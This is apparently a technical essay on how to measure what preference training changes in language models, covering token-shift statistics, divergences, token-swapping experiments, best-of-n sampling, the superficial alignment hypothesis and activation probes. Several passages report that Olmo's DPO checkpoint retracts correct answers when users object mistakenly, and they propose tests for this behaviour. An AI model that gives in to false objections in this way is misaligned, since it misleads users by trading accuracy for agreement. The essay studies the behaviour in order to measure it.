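Training meant to add knowledge can shift just as few positions. *ADEPT* (2025) applies the same analysis to continued pretraining, in which developers train a model on more text to teach it a specialized subject. For full continued pretraining, the paper reports 75.6% of positions unshifted and 5.6% shifted, close to the figures for Llama 2 Chat. A low share of shifted tokens therefore doesn't prove that training changed only style.

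Much of the agreement comes from positions where the preceding text almost determines the next token, such as the second half of a long word or the closing bracket after "212 °F". In *Nudging*, Fei, Razeghi and Singh (2024) found that on school mathematics problems, the base Llama 2 70B model gave its top token a probability below 50% at only 11% of positions. Those positions included more than 80% of the ones where the chat model's choice fell outside the base model's top three. Shifted tokens, though a small share of all tokens, are therefore a much larger share of those where the base model was uncertain.

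A 300-token answer with 7.8% of its tokens shifted contains about 23 shifted tokens, which is easily enough to change what the answer claims. Sometimes one is enough. For instance, when a user wrongly objects to a correct answer, the SFT checkpoint's reply might begin with "The" and defend the answer, while the DPO checkpoint's reply begins with "Sorry" and retracts it. After "Sorry", the SFT checkpoint might well rank every later token of the retraction first. The analysis would then record only one shifted token, an apology, even though the two replies reach opposite conclusions.

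This happens because the earlier model reads text the trained model has already written. Lin and colleagues note that a base model can fluently produce the answer after an opening such as "Thank you for asking! The". Agreement after that opening shows that the earlier model can continue the answer, but it doesn't show that the model would have started it that way.

A token ranked fourth or lower can't have a probability above 25%, because at least three others are at least as probable. So even with the rest of the answer supplied, the chance that the earlier model would sample all 23 shifted tokens is at most $0.25^{23}$, or about one in 70 trillion. This bound applies only to the exact wording, because the earlier model could express the same content in other words.

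Another reason the shifts are concentrated near the beginning is that text becomes easier to predict as context builds up, and when the next token is easy to predict, two models will usually agree on it. *LLM Probability Concentration* (2025) measures the effective number of plausible next tokens, which falls as an answer grows in both base and post-trained models. Replacing the text so far with random tokens made this number jump, and it fell again as the model kept writing. Post-training made the early fall steeper, so it also plays a part.

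In models that write out long reasoning, the differences don't fade in the same way. In *What makes Reasoning Models Different?*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) took answers from a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model and measured how often much smaller models would have chosen a different top token. For ordinary base and instruction-following models, disagreement fell to about 20% early in the answer, then rose to about 30% and stayed there. Model size doesn't seem to explain the disagreement, because a small reasoning model from the same family disagreed with the large one much less throughout. The disagreements clustered at the beginnings of sentences, on words such as "wait", "perhaps" and "alternatively". An evaluator of Olmo 3 Think who looked only at the first few dozen tokens could miss most of these differences.

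### Measure how far the probabilities moved

A base rank doesn't record how much a probability changed. Suppose the earlier model answers a yes-or-no question with "Yes" 55% of the time and "No" 45% of the time, and training changes this to 95% and 5%. The position counts as unshifted because "Yes" is the top token for both models, even though a user is now one-ninth as likely to be told "No". Conversely, if the earlier model gives five openings almost equal probabilities and the trained model slightly prefers the one that was ranked fifth, the position counts as shifted even though the probabilities barely changed.

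The Kullback-Leibler divergence at a position takes account of the probabilities of all possible tokens:

$$D_t = \sum_v \pi_\theta(v\mid c_t)\,\log\frac{\pi_\theta(v\mid c_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(v\mid c_t)}$$

Here $c_t$ is the prompt and the answer so far, $v$ runs over the vocabulary, $\pi_\theta$ is the trained model, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the earlier model. Natural logarithms give $D_t$ in nats. In the yes-or-no example, $D_t = 0.95\ln(0.95/0.55) + 0.05\ln(0.05/0.45) = 0.41$ nats.

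If the trained model generates the answers, the expected sum of $D_t$ over all positions equals the divergence between the two models' probabilities for whole answers, which the penalty in the preference-training objective limits. A small average divergence of 0.05 nats per token comes to 15 nats over a 300-token answer. Averaged on a logarithmic scale, the trained model then assigns its own answers a probability $e^{15}$, or about 3.3 million, times as high as the earlier model does.

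A total divergence of 15 nats could come from hundreds of slight preferences, such as "cannot" over "can't", or from three choices of 5 nats each that turn a refusal into an acceptance. The total alone therefore doesn't show that the content changed. The evaluator should report how the divergence is distributed across positions as well as the total, and read the passages around the largest values.

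Many recent studies use the Jensen-Shannon divergence instead:

$$\mathrm{JS}_t = \tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,M_t) + \tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,M_t), \qquad M_t = \tfrac12(\pi_\theta+\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

The Jensen-Shannon divergence treats the two models symmetrically and can't exceed $\ln 2 = 0.69$, so a few extreme positions don't dominate the average. It also works when the evaluator only has enough memory to save the most probable tokens. In the yes-or-no example it is 0.12. Unlike the Kullback-Leibler divergence, its values at each token position don't add up to a divergence for the whole answer.

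### Large gains from few changed tokens

The best evidence that few changes need not be shallow comes from reinforcement learning in which a program checks the answers, as in the last stage of Olmo's training. *Sparse but Critical* (2026), by a team at Alibaba, compares the Qwen2.5 32B base model with two models trained from it. Training kept the first, SimpleRL, fairly close to the base model. The second was trained with DAPO, which allows larger updates and has no penalty for moving away from the base model.

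On answers to AIME 2024 problems, the Jensen-Shannon divergence from the base model was close to zero at more than 98% of positions for SimpleRL and more than 83% for DAPO. Accuracy rose from 8.2% to 25.5% with SimpleRL and to 44.8% with DAPO.

These changes would look even smaller if measured by base rank. At positions with a divergence above 0.1, the trained model's top token was already among the base model's top three more than 90% of the time for SimpleRL and more than 80% for DAPO. By a rough calculation, these positions would add at most 0.2% of all tokens to the shifted category for SimpleRL and 3.4% for DAPO. Both figures are below the 7.8% for Llama 2 Chat, even though DAPO made the model more than five times as accurate on these problems.

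Other models show similar sparseness. *Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization* (2026) covers ten other combinations of base model, trained model and test, in which between 0.1% and 7.7% of positions had a divergence above 0.1.

To test whether the few changed tokens caused the gain, the Alibaba team swapped tokens between the models during generation. In the forward test, the base model writes the solution, but the trained model supplies the next token whenever the divergence exceeds a threshold. In the reverse test, the models switch roles. The table gives the results on AIME 2024, excluding swaps in which both models picked the same token.

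| Swap | Tokens changed per answer | Accuracy without swaps | Accuracy with swaps |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| SimpleRL tokens in base model's answers | 38 (3.9%) | 8.2% | over 25% |
| Base tokens in SimpleRL's answers | 29 (5.0%) | 25.5% | under 8.3% |
| DAPO tokens in base model's answers | 280 (7.8%) | 8.2% | over 44% |
| Base tokens in DAPO's answers | 173 (10.1%) | 44.8% | under 8.5% |

Swapping a few dozen tokens per answer was enough to bring the base model to SimpleRL's accuracy. On AIME 2025, an average of 13 swaps raised accuracy from 5.3% to over 14%. That is slightly above SimpleRL's 12.7%, though the difference means little with 30 problems. Accuracy rose steadily with the number of swaps allowed, so the gain didn't depend on a single token.

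The forward test is the more convincing of the two, because spoiling a solution is much easier than repairing one. But the trained model had to run at every step to identify where the two models' predictions differed and to supply the better token. The base model could finish the solutions with this help, but the experiment doesn't show whether it could have found the right tokens on its own.

The changed tokens would also be hard to classify by eye. They included common function words and fragments of equations as well as words associated with reasoning. "The" was among the most frequent tokens at high-divergence positions, though in most places where it appeared, the two models hardly differed. Many of the base model's replacements looked reasonable, and often interchangeable with the originals, yet they led to worse solutions. A word cloud of shifted tokens is therefore weak evidence that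 a change was cosmetic.

### Why SFT moves more tokens than reinforcement learning

In *The Imitation Game*, Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026) trained models on synthetic reasoning problems using either SFT or group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement-learning method that samples several answers to each problem and reinforces those that score better than the group's average. They then used Lin and colleagues' categories to compare each trained model with the instruction-tuned model it started from.

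| Training | Unshifted | Marginal | Shifted |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| SFT | 78.9% | 15.6% | 5.5% |
| GRPO | 95.1% | 4.8% | 0.2% |

GRPO shifted far fewer tokens than SFT but improved mathematics more, so the share of shifted tokens doesn't measure how much a model improved. Average scores on mathematics tests rose by 4.8, 2.7 and 9.7 points in the three models after GRPO, compared with 0.8, 2.4 and 8.5 points after SFT.

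The number of tokens that shift may partly depend on how unfamiliar the training text was to the model. The example answers in SFT come from another model or a person, whereas in GRPO a model learns from its own answers, which consist mostly of tokens it already gave high probability. *Sparse but Critical* also reports denser changes after SFT than after reinforcement learning on the same Qwen2.5 model. Olmo's DPO data consists largely of text from other models, so DPO could well shift more of Olmo's tokens than reinforcement learning would, without changing its abilities more.

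Zhang and colleagues also see a difference in the kinds of words that shifted. They read the words that shifted after SFT, including "requested", "allowed" and "output", as reflecting the style of the training problems, and those that shifted after GRPO, including "count", "sum" and "determined", as reflecting reasoning. That may be right, but the training problems are full of counting and sums, so the subject matter could also explain the GRPO words. Swapping the tokens and checking the answers would be a better test.

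### What a few helpful words can do

Fei and colleagues applied the idea behind base rank to text generation in a method called nudging. A large base model writes the answer, and a small post-trained model supplies one word whenever the base model's probability for its most likely next token falls below a threshold, usually 0.3 or 0.4. Neither model needs further training. The small model supplied about 10% of the tokens in most cases.

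| Model | Average of 11 benchmarks | GSM8K (mathematics) | Joining last letters of words |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 2 70B, base | 33.8 | 10.0 | 1.3 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 42.5 | 25.5 | 7.3 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 56.7 | 48.5 | 31.3 |
| 70B base, nudged by 7B Chat | 57.9 | 46.2 | 38.7 |

The combination did about as well as the large chat model and much better than either of its parts. The 7B model solved only a quarter of the GSM8K problems on its own, so it could not have supplied the mathematical ability, and the larger base model must already have had most of it. Fei and colleagues conclude that post-training and core abilities are largely separable.

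The words that made the difference were mostly the kind that Lin and colleagues call stylistic, so a word that is only style in the finished text can still affect the content. When asked how many slices of apple three people ate, the 70B base model wrote "1 + 1 + 1 = 3". When nudged to open with an offer to solve the problem step by step, it worked out each person's share and reached the correct total of 6. A rewriter could delete that opening from the finished answer without losing any content, but if the model hadn't written it, the answer might have been wrong.

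Some of the gain comes simply from the small model also determining when a response ends. Base models often answer a question and then generate another one. On the mathematics tests, Fei and colleagues graded the last number in each response, so a base model that ran on could lose credit for a correct answer. The base model's score of 10.0 on GSM8K probably understates what it could solve.

The experiment also compares a base model with a model that has been through all of post-training. An SFT checkpoint already ends its answers at the right point and usually shows its working, so nudging it with a DPO checkpoint would add less than nudging a base model.

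### Comparing the SFT and DPO checkpoints

A few studies have compared probabilities before and after the preference stage alone. The closest is *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Liu and Cohan, 2024). They trained a Mistral 7B SFT checkpoint with DPO on about 64,000 preference pairs, which raised its AlpacaEval 2 score from 7.6 to 14.0 with $\beta = 0.1$ and to 16.3 with $\beta = 0.01$. On held-out answers, DPO somewhat lowered the probabilities of most tokens and greatly changed those of a small share. A smaller $\beta$ increased that share. They averaged over all occurrences of each token, so the results show which tokens' probabilities changed but not where in an answer the changes occurred.

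Their results for whole answers show that training can shift probabilities without changing which answer ranks higher. The model gave the chosen answer a higher probability than the rejected one in 43.5% of held-out pairs before DPO and in 49.5% after DPO with $\beta$ at 0.1. Relative to the SFT checkpoint, however, training had moved the probabilities in the chosen answer's favour in 71.8% of pairs, and in many of these the rejected answer was still more probable.

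Changes in how widely a model spreads its probabilities also suggest that SFT changes the model more than preference training does. *Beyond Surface Alignment* reports that, in one publicly released series of checkpoints, the effective number of plausible next tokens during story writing fell from 4.05 to 2.35 during SFT, then only to 2.17 with DPO or 2.19 with PPO. For the 13B OLMo 2 model, the larger drop came after SFT, so an evaluator can't assume either pattern for Olmo 3.

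A general fall in token probabilities after DPO is easy to misread as damage. *DPO-Shift* (2025) finds that between the SFT and DPO checkpoints, the likelihoods of both the chosen and the rejected answers on test data drop sharply. *From r to Q* (2024) explains why a fall of this kind is to be expected. For answers drawn from the reference model,

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\!\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right] = -D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta\big) \le 0$$

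For answers that the reference model writes, the average change in log-probability is zero when training starts and can't be positive afterwards, whatever the model learns. Developers often run SFT on the chosen answers before DPO, so these answers resemble the reference model's own writing and tend to become less probable during DPO. For answers that the trained model writes, the average change can't be negative.

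Whether token probabilities rise or fall therefore depends on who wrote the text, so the evaluator should use text from both checkpoints. *A Token-Level Analysis of Sampled-Token Reverse-KL On-Policy Distillation* (2026) does this for a small Qwen3 model before and after training on its own answers under a teacher's guidance. Both checkpoints answered the same mathematics problems, and the researchers computed the probability of all 1.84 million tokens under each checkpoint. Tokens that the earlier checkpoint wrote tended to become less probable, while those from the later checkpoint included a group that had become much more probable. Scoring only the later checkpoint's answers, as Lin and colleagues did, would have missed the habits that training suppressed.

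For Olmo 3 Instruct 7B, the evaluator would sample several answers to each prompt from both the SFT and DPO checkpoints, then score every token under both. The two checkpoints should receive the same chat format, which a base model may not have been trained on. At each position, the evaluator records the base rank, the two divergences and the SFT checkpoint's uncertainty. The results are easier to interpret when split by prompt type (chat, mathematics and factual questions) and by whether the SFT checkpoint strongly favoured one token.

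Any further training shifts some tokens, so the evaluator needs a baseline for these numbers. The SFT checkpoint given more SFT on only the chosen answers would be a good baseline here too. If it shifts as many tokens as DPO but its win rate doesn't rise, the number of shifted tokens doesn't explain the judged gain, and the evaluator should look at the tokens that only DPO shifted.

The next step is to swap tokens, as the Alibaba team did. The SFT checkpoint generates answers to the AlpacaEval prompts, and the DPO checkpoint supplies the token wherever the divergence is above 0.1. If the length-controlled win rate rises from 21.8% to about 43%, those tokens are enough to produce the gain. The evaluator can then limit swaps to headings, bullet points and opening phrases. If most of the gain remains, it depends on tokens that look like style. The evaluator still has to check whether the claims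 in the answers changed too, as the apple problem shows.

The same method could help explain why, in Blank and colleagues' test, the DPO checkpoint gave in to a user's mistaken objections 32% of the time and the SFT checkpoint only 12%. The evaluator could have the DPO checkpoint generate the first five tokens of each reply and the SFT checkpoint generate the rest. If the rate rises to nearly 32%, DPO changed how the model opens its reply, and the SFT checkpoint will complete a retraction that the DPO checkpoint has begun. If the rate stays near 12%, the SFT checkpoint can keep to the correct answer after an apologetic opening, and the difference must depend on tokens that the DPO checkpoint generates later in the reply.

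## Test whether the earlier model could already give the same answers

In the nudging and token-swapping experiments, a trained model helped the base model at every step. In a stricter test without that help, the evaluator gives the earlier checkpoint a better prompt, or samples several answers from it and keeps the best, then compares the results with the later checkpoint's unaided answers. If they match, training probably selected behaviour that was already available. A mismatch is harder to interpret, because a prompt nobody tried might have produced a match.

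### The superficial alignment hypothesis

*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposes the idea behind this test, the superficial alignment hypothesis. It holds that a model's knowledge and capabilities are "learnt almost entirely during pretraining", while later training teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". On this view, a base model can already write like a forum troll, a textbook or a helpful assistant, and a fairly small set of post-training examples should be enough to make it write like the assistant.

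"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" tested this by giving a 65-billion-parameter Llama model supervised fine-tuning on 1,000 carefully chosen examples and no preference training. Crowd workers compared its answers to 300 prompts with those of other assistants. They rated its answers equal to or better than GPT-4's 43% of the time, and equal to or better than those of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback, 65% of the time.

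A small amount of SFT can evidently be very effective with a strong base model. The experiment is weaker evidence about preference training, because DaVinci003 came from a different base model. It also relies on people's preferences, which may not reflect differences in ability.

### Why the objective only reweights answers

The exact solution to the preference-training objective only reweights the earlier model's answers, which seems to support the hypothesis. Rafailov and colleagues derive that solution as follows. For a single prompt, let $\pi(y)$ be the trained model's probability of answer $y$ and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)$ the earlier model's. The objective is to maximize

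$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) \;-\; \beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}$$

Dividing by $-\beta$ turns this into something to minimize:

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\left(\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)} - \frac{r(y)}{\beta}\right)$$

Now define a new set of probabilities, with $Z$ chosen so that they sum to one:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Taking logarithms gives $\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y) + r(y)/\beta = \log\pi^*(y) + \log Z$. Substituting this into the sum leaves

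$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*) - \log Z$$

$Z$ doesn't depend on $\pi$, and the divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the best solution.

Suppose there are only three possible answers to the boiling-point question, and $\beta$ is 0.5:

| Answer | Earlier probability | Reward | $e^{r/\beta}$ | New probability |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| "100 °C." | 0.70 | 0 | 1 | 0.24 |
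| Full sentence with the Fahrenheit figure | 0.30 | 1 | 7.4 | 0.76 |
| The same, plus the effect of altitude | 0 | 5 | 22,026 | 0 |

The third answer has by far the highest reward, but its probability stays at zero, because zero multiplied by anything is zero.

In practice this rules out very little. A language model gives every next token at least a tiny probability, so nearly every text has some probability. If the earlier model gave the third answer once in 10,000 tries, the same formula would raise its probability to 43%. Halving $\beta$ would raise it above 99.9%. This would still be reweighting under the formula, although most users of the earlier model would never have seen the answer.

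Real training also only approximates this solution. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that there may be no parameter setting that produces exactly the target probabilities. They treat the earlier model as a prior belief and the reward as evidence that updates it, so training approximates the updated belief. DPO makes this approximation from a limited number of pairs, so on other prompts probability may also move towards worse answers.

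### Keep the best of several answers

Korbak and colleagues note that changing how the model's answers are sampled, without changing its weights, can also approximate the same target. The simplest version is best-of-$n$ sampling, in which the evaluator draws $n$ answers from the earlier model, scores them with a reward model and keeps the highest-scoring one.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give the exact probability of ending up with each answer, assuming no two answers have the same reward:

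$$\pi^{(n)}(y) = F(y)^n - F^-(y)^n$$

$F(y)$ is the chance that a single random answer scores no higher than $y$, and $F^-(y)$ is the chance that it scores strictly lower. In the example where only the first two answers are possible, best-of-4 returns "100 °C." only if all four draws produce it, which happens with probability $0.70^4 = 0.24$. The longer answer gets the remaining 0.76. Reweighting gave the same probabilities.

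Best-of-n can multiply an answer's probability by at most $n$, so a rare answer stays rare when $n$ is small. If the earlier model gives the altitude answer once in 10,000 tries, best-of-4 returns it about four times in 10,000, far short of 43%. This limit makes best-of-n a useful comparison for an evaluator, because if the best of 16 SFT answers is as good as the DPO checkpoint's usual answer, the SFT checkpoint must have been producing answers of that quality fairly often.

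Beirami and colleagues also prove that the best of $n$ answers beats a single answer from the same model at most $n/(n+1)$ of the time, as scored by the reward used for selection. That limit is 75% for three answers and 94% for 16. By the rough conversion from AlpacaEval scores, Olmo's DPO checkpoint should beat its SFT checkpoint about 73% of the time. If the selector shared the judge's preferences and the judge were consistent, picking the best of three SFT answers could produce a gain of about the same size. The AlpacaEval win rate could therefore double using only answers that the SFT checkpoint could already write.

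Best-of-n would also achieve this with very little change to the model's probabilities. Its divergence from the earlier model is at most $\log n - (n-1)/n$, or 0.43 nats for three answers. A preference-trained model can easily drift much further. Best-of-n would need about nine million samples to reach the 15 nats in the earlier example of a 300-token answer. The extra drift may be harmless rewording, but it could also include changes that the judge never rewarded.

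An evaluator should use one judge to select the answers and another to compare them with the DPO checkpoint's. If the same judge does both, the selected answers may win because they fit its biases.

### What a prompt can draw out of a base model

Lin and colleagues tested whether a prompt alone could replace post-training. Their method, URIAL, puts the same general instructions and three example conversations before every question, 1,011 tokens in all. Most of the example answers open by engaging with the question, go through numbered points and end with a friendly summary. GPT models scored the answers to 1,000 instructions from 1 to 5 on six qualities, and the table shows the averages.

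| Model | Base, simple prompt | Base, URIAL | Post-trained |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 2 7B | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| Mistral 7B | – | 4.63 | 4.44 |
| Llama 2 70B | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 |

With URIAL, two of the three base models scored higher than their post-trained versions. The post-trained Mistral model had only SFT, but Llama 2 70B Chat also had preference training. The style of the examples made much of the difference. When Lin and colleagues gave Llama 2 7B examples with plain answers, it scored only 3.18. Model judges tend to give higher scores to the style that URIAL demonstrates, so some of the gain may be in presentation rather than substance.

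Prompting can also reveal knowledge that post-training has made harder to reach. The Mistral base model with URIAL correctly said that Facebook had changed its corporate name, while the post-trained version said it had not. This is a single example, but it's a good reason to compare individual answers as well as scores. Lin and colleagues advise that coding, mathematics and agent tasks may still need further training.

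### Why answers become less varied

Two models can have the same average score and still write very different answers. In *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024) examined the answers themselves, starting from the common observation that post-trained models give much the same answer each time someone asks the same question. On a set of open-ended questions, two answers from the Llama 2 7B base model shared 11% of their distinct words on average, compared with 34% for the chat model.

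Lake and colleagues attribute most of this loss of variety to two harmless causes. One is quality control, since base model answers containing material missing from the chat model's answer tended to be unhelpful. The other is that the chat model combines information. Its answers were nearly four times as long and often covered points scattered across several base answers. On contested yes-or-no questions, the base model usually took one side, while the chat model usually presented both. The paper's title refers to this shift from different views in different answers to several views within one answer.

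They then tried to make the base model reproduce the chat model's answers. The most successful prompts included a summary of the target answer. The closest of five attempts shared 33% of its words with the target, almost the same as the 34% that two of the chat model's own answers shared with each other.

This test favored the base model because it compared the best of five attempts with an average, and the summary supplied much of the content. A wrong number would also barely change the word overlap. The result shows that a base model can write such an answer once someone has specified what to include, but deciding what to include is a large part of being helpful.

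Karouzos and colleagues measured how varied Olmo 3 7B's answers were at each training stage by sampling 16 answers per prompt and comparing their meanings. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's variety, averaged over 15 tasks.

| Model | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Olmo 3 Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| Olmo 3 Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |

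DPO removed more than a third of the variety that Instruct still had after SFT, but very little from Think. The researchers attribute this difference to Think's SFT data, which came from only two teacher models and so left little variety for DPO to remove.

They also checked how much of the loss of diversity between the base and post-trained models came from removing wrong answers. When they counted only correct answers, 83% of the loss remained on IFEval, 57% to 64% on mathematics, 38% on one coding test and less than 10% on another. Removing wrong answers therefore explains most of the loss on these coding tests but little of it on following instructions, where the correct answers themselves became more alike.

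When a model's answers vary, an evaluator can get better results by sampling repeatedly. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised the Olmo base model's accuracy on GSM8K by 24%. If that means percentage points, accuracy rose from 56% to about 80%, which matches the finished Instruct model's accuracy with a single attempt. The Think model gained only 0.4%, because its 16 answers were nearly always the same.

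### Where prompting falls short

Later tests of URIAL were less favourable. In *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) tried it on nine base models with MT-Bench. In this benchmark, GPT-4 scores a first answer and the answer to a follow-up request, each out of 10. On the first answer, only two of the nine base models scored higher with URIAL than their post-trained versions did, and Lin and colleagues had also tested both of those. On the follow-up, all nine scored lower.

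| Model | First answer, URIAL | First answer, post-trained | Follow-up, URIAL | Follow-up, post-trained |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 2 70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.95 | 8.27 | 5.31 | 7.73 |
| Llama 3 70B | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

The prompt caused part of the gap. URIAL's examples contain no follow-up requests, and adding some raised Llama 3.1 8B's follow-up score from 5.31 to as much as 6.71. Adding three examples found by searching for effective ones raised its first-answer score to 7.81. Both scores were below the post-trained model's. Adding randomly chosen high-quality examples stopped helping after about 10 to 30.

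Zhao and colleagues also compared SFT and prompting using the same examples. On Mistral 7B, the two did about equally well on first answers with up to 50 examples, and SFT kept improving with more. SFT did clearly better on follow-ups, even though none of its examples included one. Prompted models seem to copy the form of the examples closely, while training on them generalizes further.

Some of URIAL's success came from how Lin and colleagues sampled the answers rather than from the prompt. They always took the most probable token and penalized repetition. With those settings, the Mistral 7B v0.2 base model scored 6.61 on first answers with no examples, compared with 7.00 with URIAL. The post-trained model scored well under almost any settings. An evaluator should tune the sampling settings for the earlier checkpoint before concluding that it can't match the later one.

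All of these experiments start from base models. To isolate the effect of preference training in Olmo 3, an evaluator would prompt the SFT checkpoint instead, using a few of the DPO checkpoint's answers to other questions as examples.

### The objection that reasoning keeps improving

If post-training only teaches a format, its benefits should level off after a few examples. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) found that they often don't. They trained Llama and Mistral base models with SFT on up to 10,000 examples in mathematics, coding, instruction following and multi-step questions. Scores kept rising, though each further gain took more data. They followed a power law, $P \propto D^{1/b}$, where $P$ is performance, $D$ is the number of examples and $b$ is a constant fitted to each case.

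They then had GPT-4o classify the mistakes. Formatting errors had mostly levelled off after 100 examples, while reasoning errors kept falling up to the full dataset. This fits the hypothesis for style but suggests that improving reasoning takes more than a change of style.

Another of their experiments shows that choosing by win rate alone can select the less accurate model. They trained one copy of Llama 3 8B on Zhou and colleagues' 1,000 general examples and another on 1,000 mathematics examples. On GSM8K, the general model got 14.7% of the answers right and the mathematics model 46.5%. When GPT-4o compared the two models' answers to the same problems, it preferred the general model's 84.4% of the time and the mathematics model's 0.24% of the time.

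Raghavendra and colleagues conclude that the hypothesis is at best an oversimplification. But steady improvement with more examples doesn't prove that the base model lacked the ability, because the examples could also make it use an existing ability more reliably. The Olmo 3 base model, for instance, solved nearly all GSM8K problems at least once in 16 attempts. Raghavendra and colleagues also report a result that fits this explanation. They wrote 100 questions about news from after their base model's knowledge cutoff, and the model answered 8% correctly. After SFT on multi-step questions that contained no later news, it answered 32% correctly. The extra correct answers must have come from better guesses or from knowledge the base model already had.

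Their experiments also use only SFT, so they show that further training of a base model can greatly improve reasoning scores, but not that preference training does.

### Measure how much information the model needs

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, reply that the dispute comes from a vague definition. They propose measuring how much information someone must add to a model for it to reach a given score. The task complexity, given a model, is the length of the shortest program that reaches that score with the model's help:

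$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P\,\{\mathrm{len}(P) : \mathrm{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\}$$

Here $T$ is the task, $\delta$ is the target score, $\theta$ is the model's weights, and $P_\theta$ is a program $P$ that can use those weights. The program's length includes any prompt, training data or extra weights it contains, but not the model itself or standard software libraries. In these terms, the hypothesis is that many tasks that would otherwise need a very long program need only a short one once a pretrained model is available.

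Nobody can compute the shortest program exactly, so the researchers searched for short ones and treated their lengths as upper bounds. The shortest useful programs were prompts. Somewhat longer ones contained compressed examples and trained the model on them before it answered, and the longest contained small sets of additional weights.

The pretrained models in the study scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on GSM8K before adaptation. A program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes) raised Olmo 3 32B to 72.2%, and one of 151 kilobytes raised it to 78.4%.

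This also explains how Raghavendra and colleagues' results can fit the hypothesis. A short program may be enough for a good score, while the last few points take far more information. Even the largest programs barely improved on 78.4%. But the hypothesis is weaker under the new definition than under the original one. Slow improvement can't refute it, because the definition doesn't specify how short the program or how high the score must be. Some of the short programs also train the model, so finding a short program doesn't mean that the weights stayed the same.

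Vergara-Browne and colleagues then compared models before and after post-training. The pretrained Olmo 3 7B needed a program of about 625 kilobytes to reach its best score on GSM8K and about 3 megabytes on IFEval. Programs longer than about 1.25 kilobytes had little effect on the post-trained model's scores. Post-training shortened the necessary programs by a factor of hundreds or thousands.

Part of that reduction may come from the post-training data, which included training examples for both tests. Post-training may also have done more than make existing abilities easier to access. For SmolLM3, another open model, the best GSM8K score the researchers found with any program was 58.4% before post-training and 82.8% after it, though a better program might close that gap. Measuring Olmo's SFT and DPO checkpoints in the same way would show how much of the reduction comes from preference training.

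### What "already available" means for a user

Suppose the SFT checkpoint answers a question correctly one time in ten and the DPO checkpoint nine times in ten. By most of these tests, the SFT checkpoint could already give the correct answer. But a user who asked it once would probably have received a wrong answer, with no way of knowing that it could give a correct one.

Sampling 16 answers would probably turn up the correct one, but the user would have to recognize it. Majority voting, which picks the most common answer, works only if the model gives the correct answer more often than any particular wrong one. Karouzos and colleagues found that majority voting lowered every model's accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, because the most common answer was often the misconception.

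A good prompt has a similar problem, since someone has to find the right 545 bytes of text before anyone can paste them in. Vergara-Browne and colleagues count only the length of the finished program, not the training data and trial runs they used to find it.

An evaluator should report how much help the SFT checkpoint needed to match the DPO checkpoint. If an ordinary request for more detail is enough, preference training mostly saved users the effort of asking. If it takes an expert's prompt, or 16 samples and a reliable way to choose among them, preference training gave most users answers they couldn't have gotten themselves, even if the model gained no new ability.

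Harmful behaviour can also be present before preference training. Olmo's SFT checkpoint already gave up some correct answers when a user objected. DPO may only have made this more common, but users of the DPO checkpoint will see it nearly three times as often. The evaluator can test whether the firmer behaviour is still available by asking the DPO checkpoint to keep its answer unless the user gives a good reason to change it. If the rate falls back to the SFT checkpoint's level, the firmer behaviour is still available, but users have to know to ask for it.

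## Probe what the model represents and how it uses it

When Olmo's DPO checkpoint gives up a correct answer because a user objects, it may no longer represent that answer as correct, or it may still do so and retract the answer anyway. The reply looks the same either way, but an evaluator who has the weights can look for the difference in the model's activations, the numbers it computes while producing a reply.

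### How probes, steering and patching work

A language model processes text in a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a list of numbers for every token position, and researchers treat each list as a point in a space with many dimensions. GPT-2 medium, a small older model, has 24 layers and computes 1,024 numbers per position at each one. Each position can draw on earlier positions but not later ones, and the model computes its next token from the last position in the last layer.

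A linear probe is a simple classifier that takes these numbers as input:

$$P(\text{property}\mid h) = \sigma(w\cdot h + b)$$

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, trained a probe to detect toxic language in GPT-2 medium. They ran 561,808 labelled comments through the model, averaged the last-layer activations over each comment, and fitted the probe on 90% of the comments. It classified 94% of the remaining 10% correctly.

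The weights of a probe define a direction in activation space. Researchers often find a direction more simply, by averaging the activations for true statements and subtracting the average for false ones. They can then steer the model by adding a multiple of that direction, $t$, or remove a direction by subtracting the activation's component along it:

$$h \to h + \lambda t \qquad\qquad h \to h - (\hat r\cdot h)\,\hat r$$

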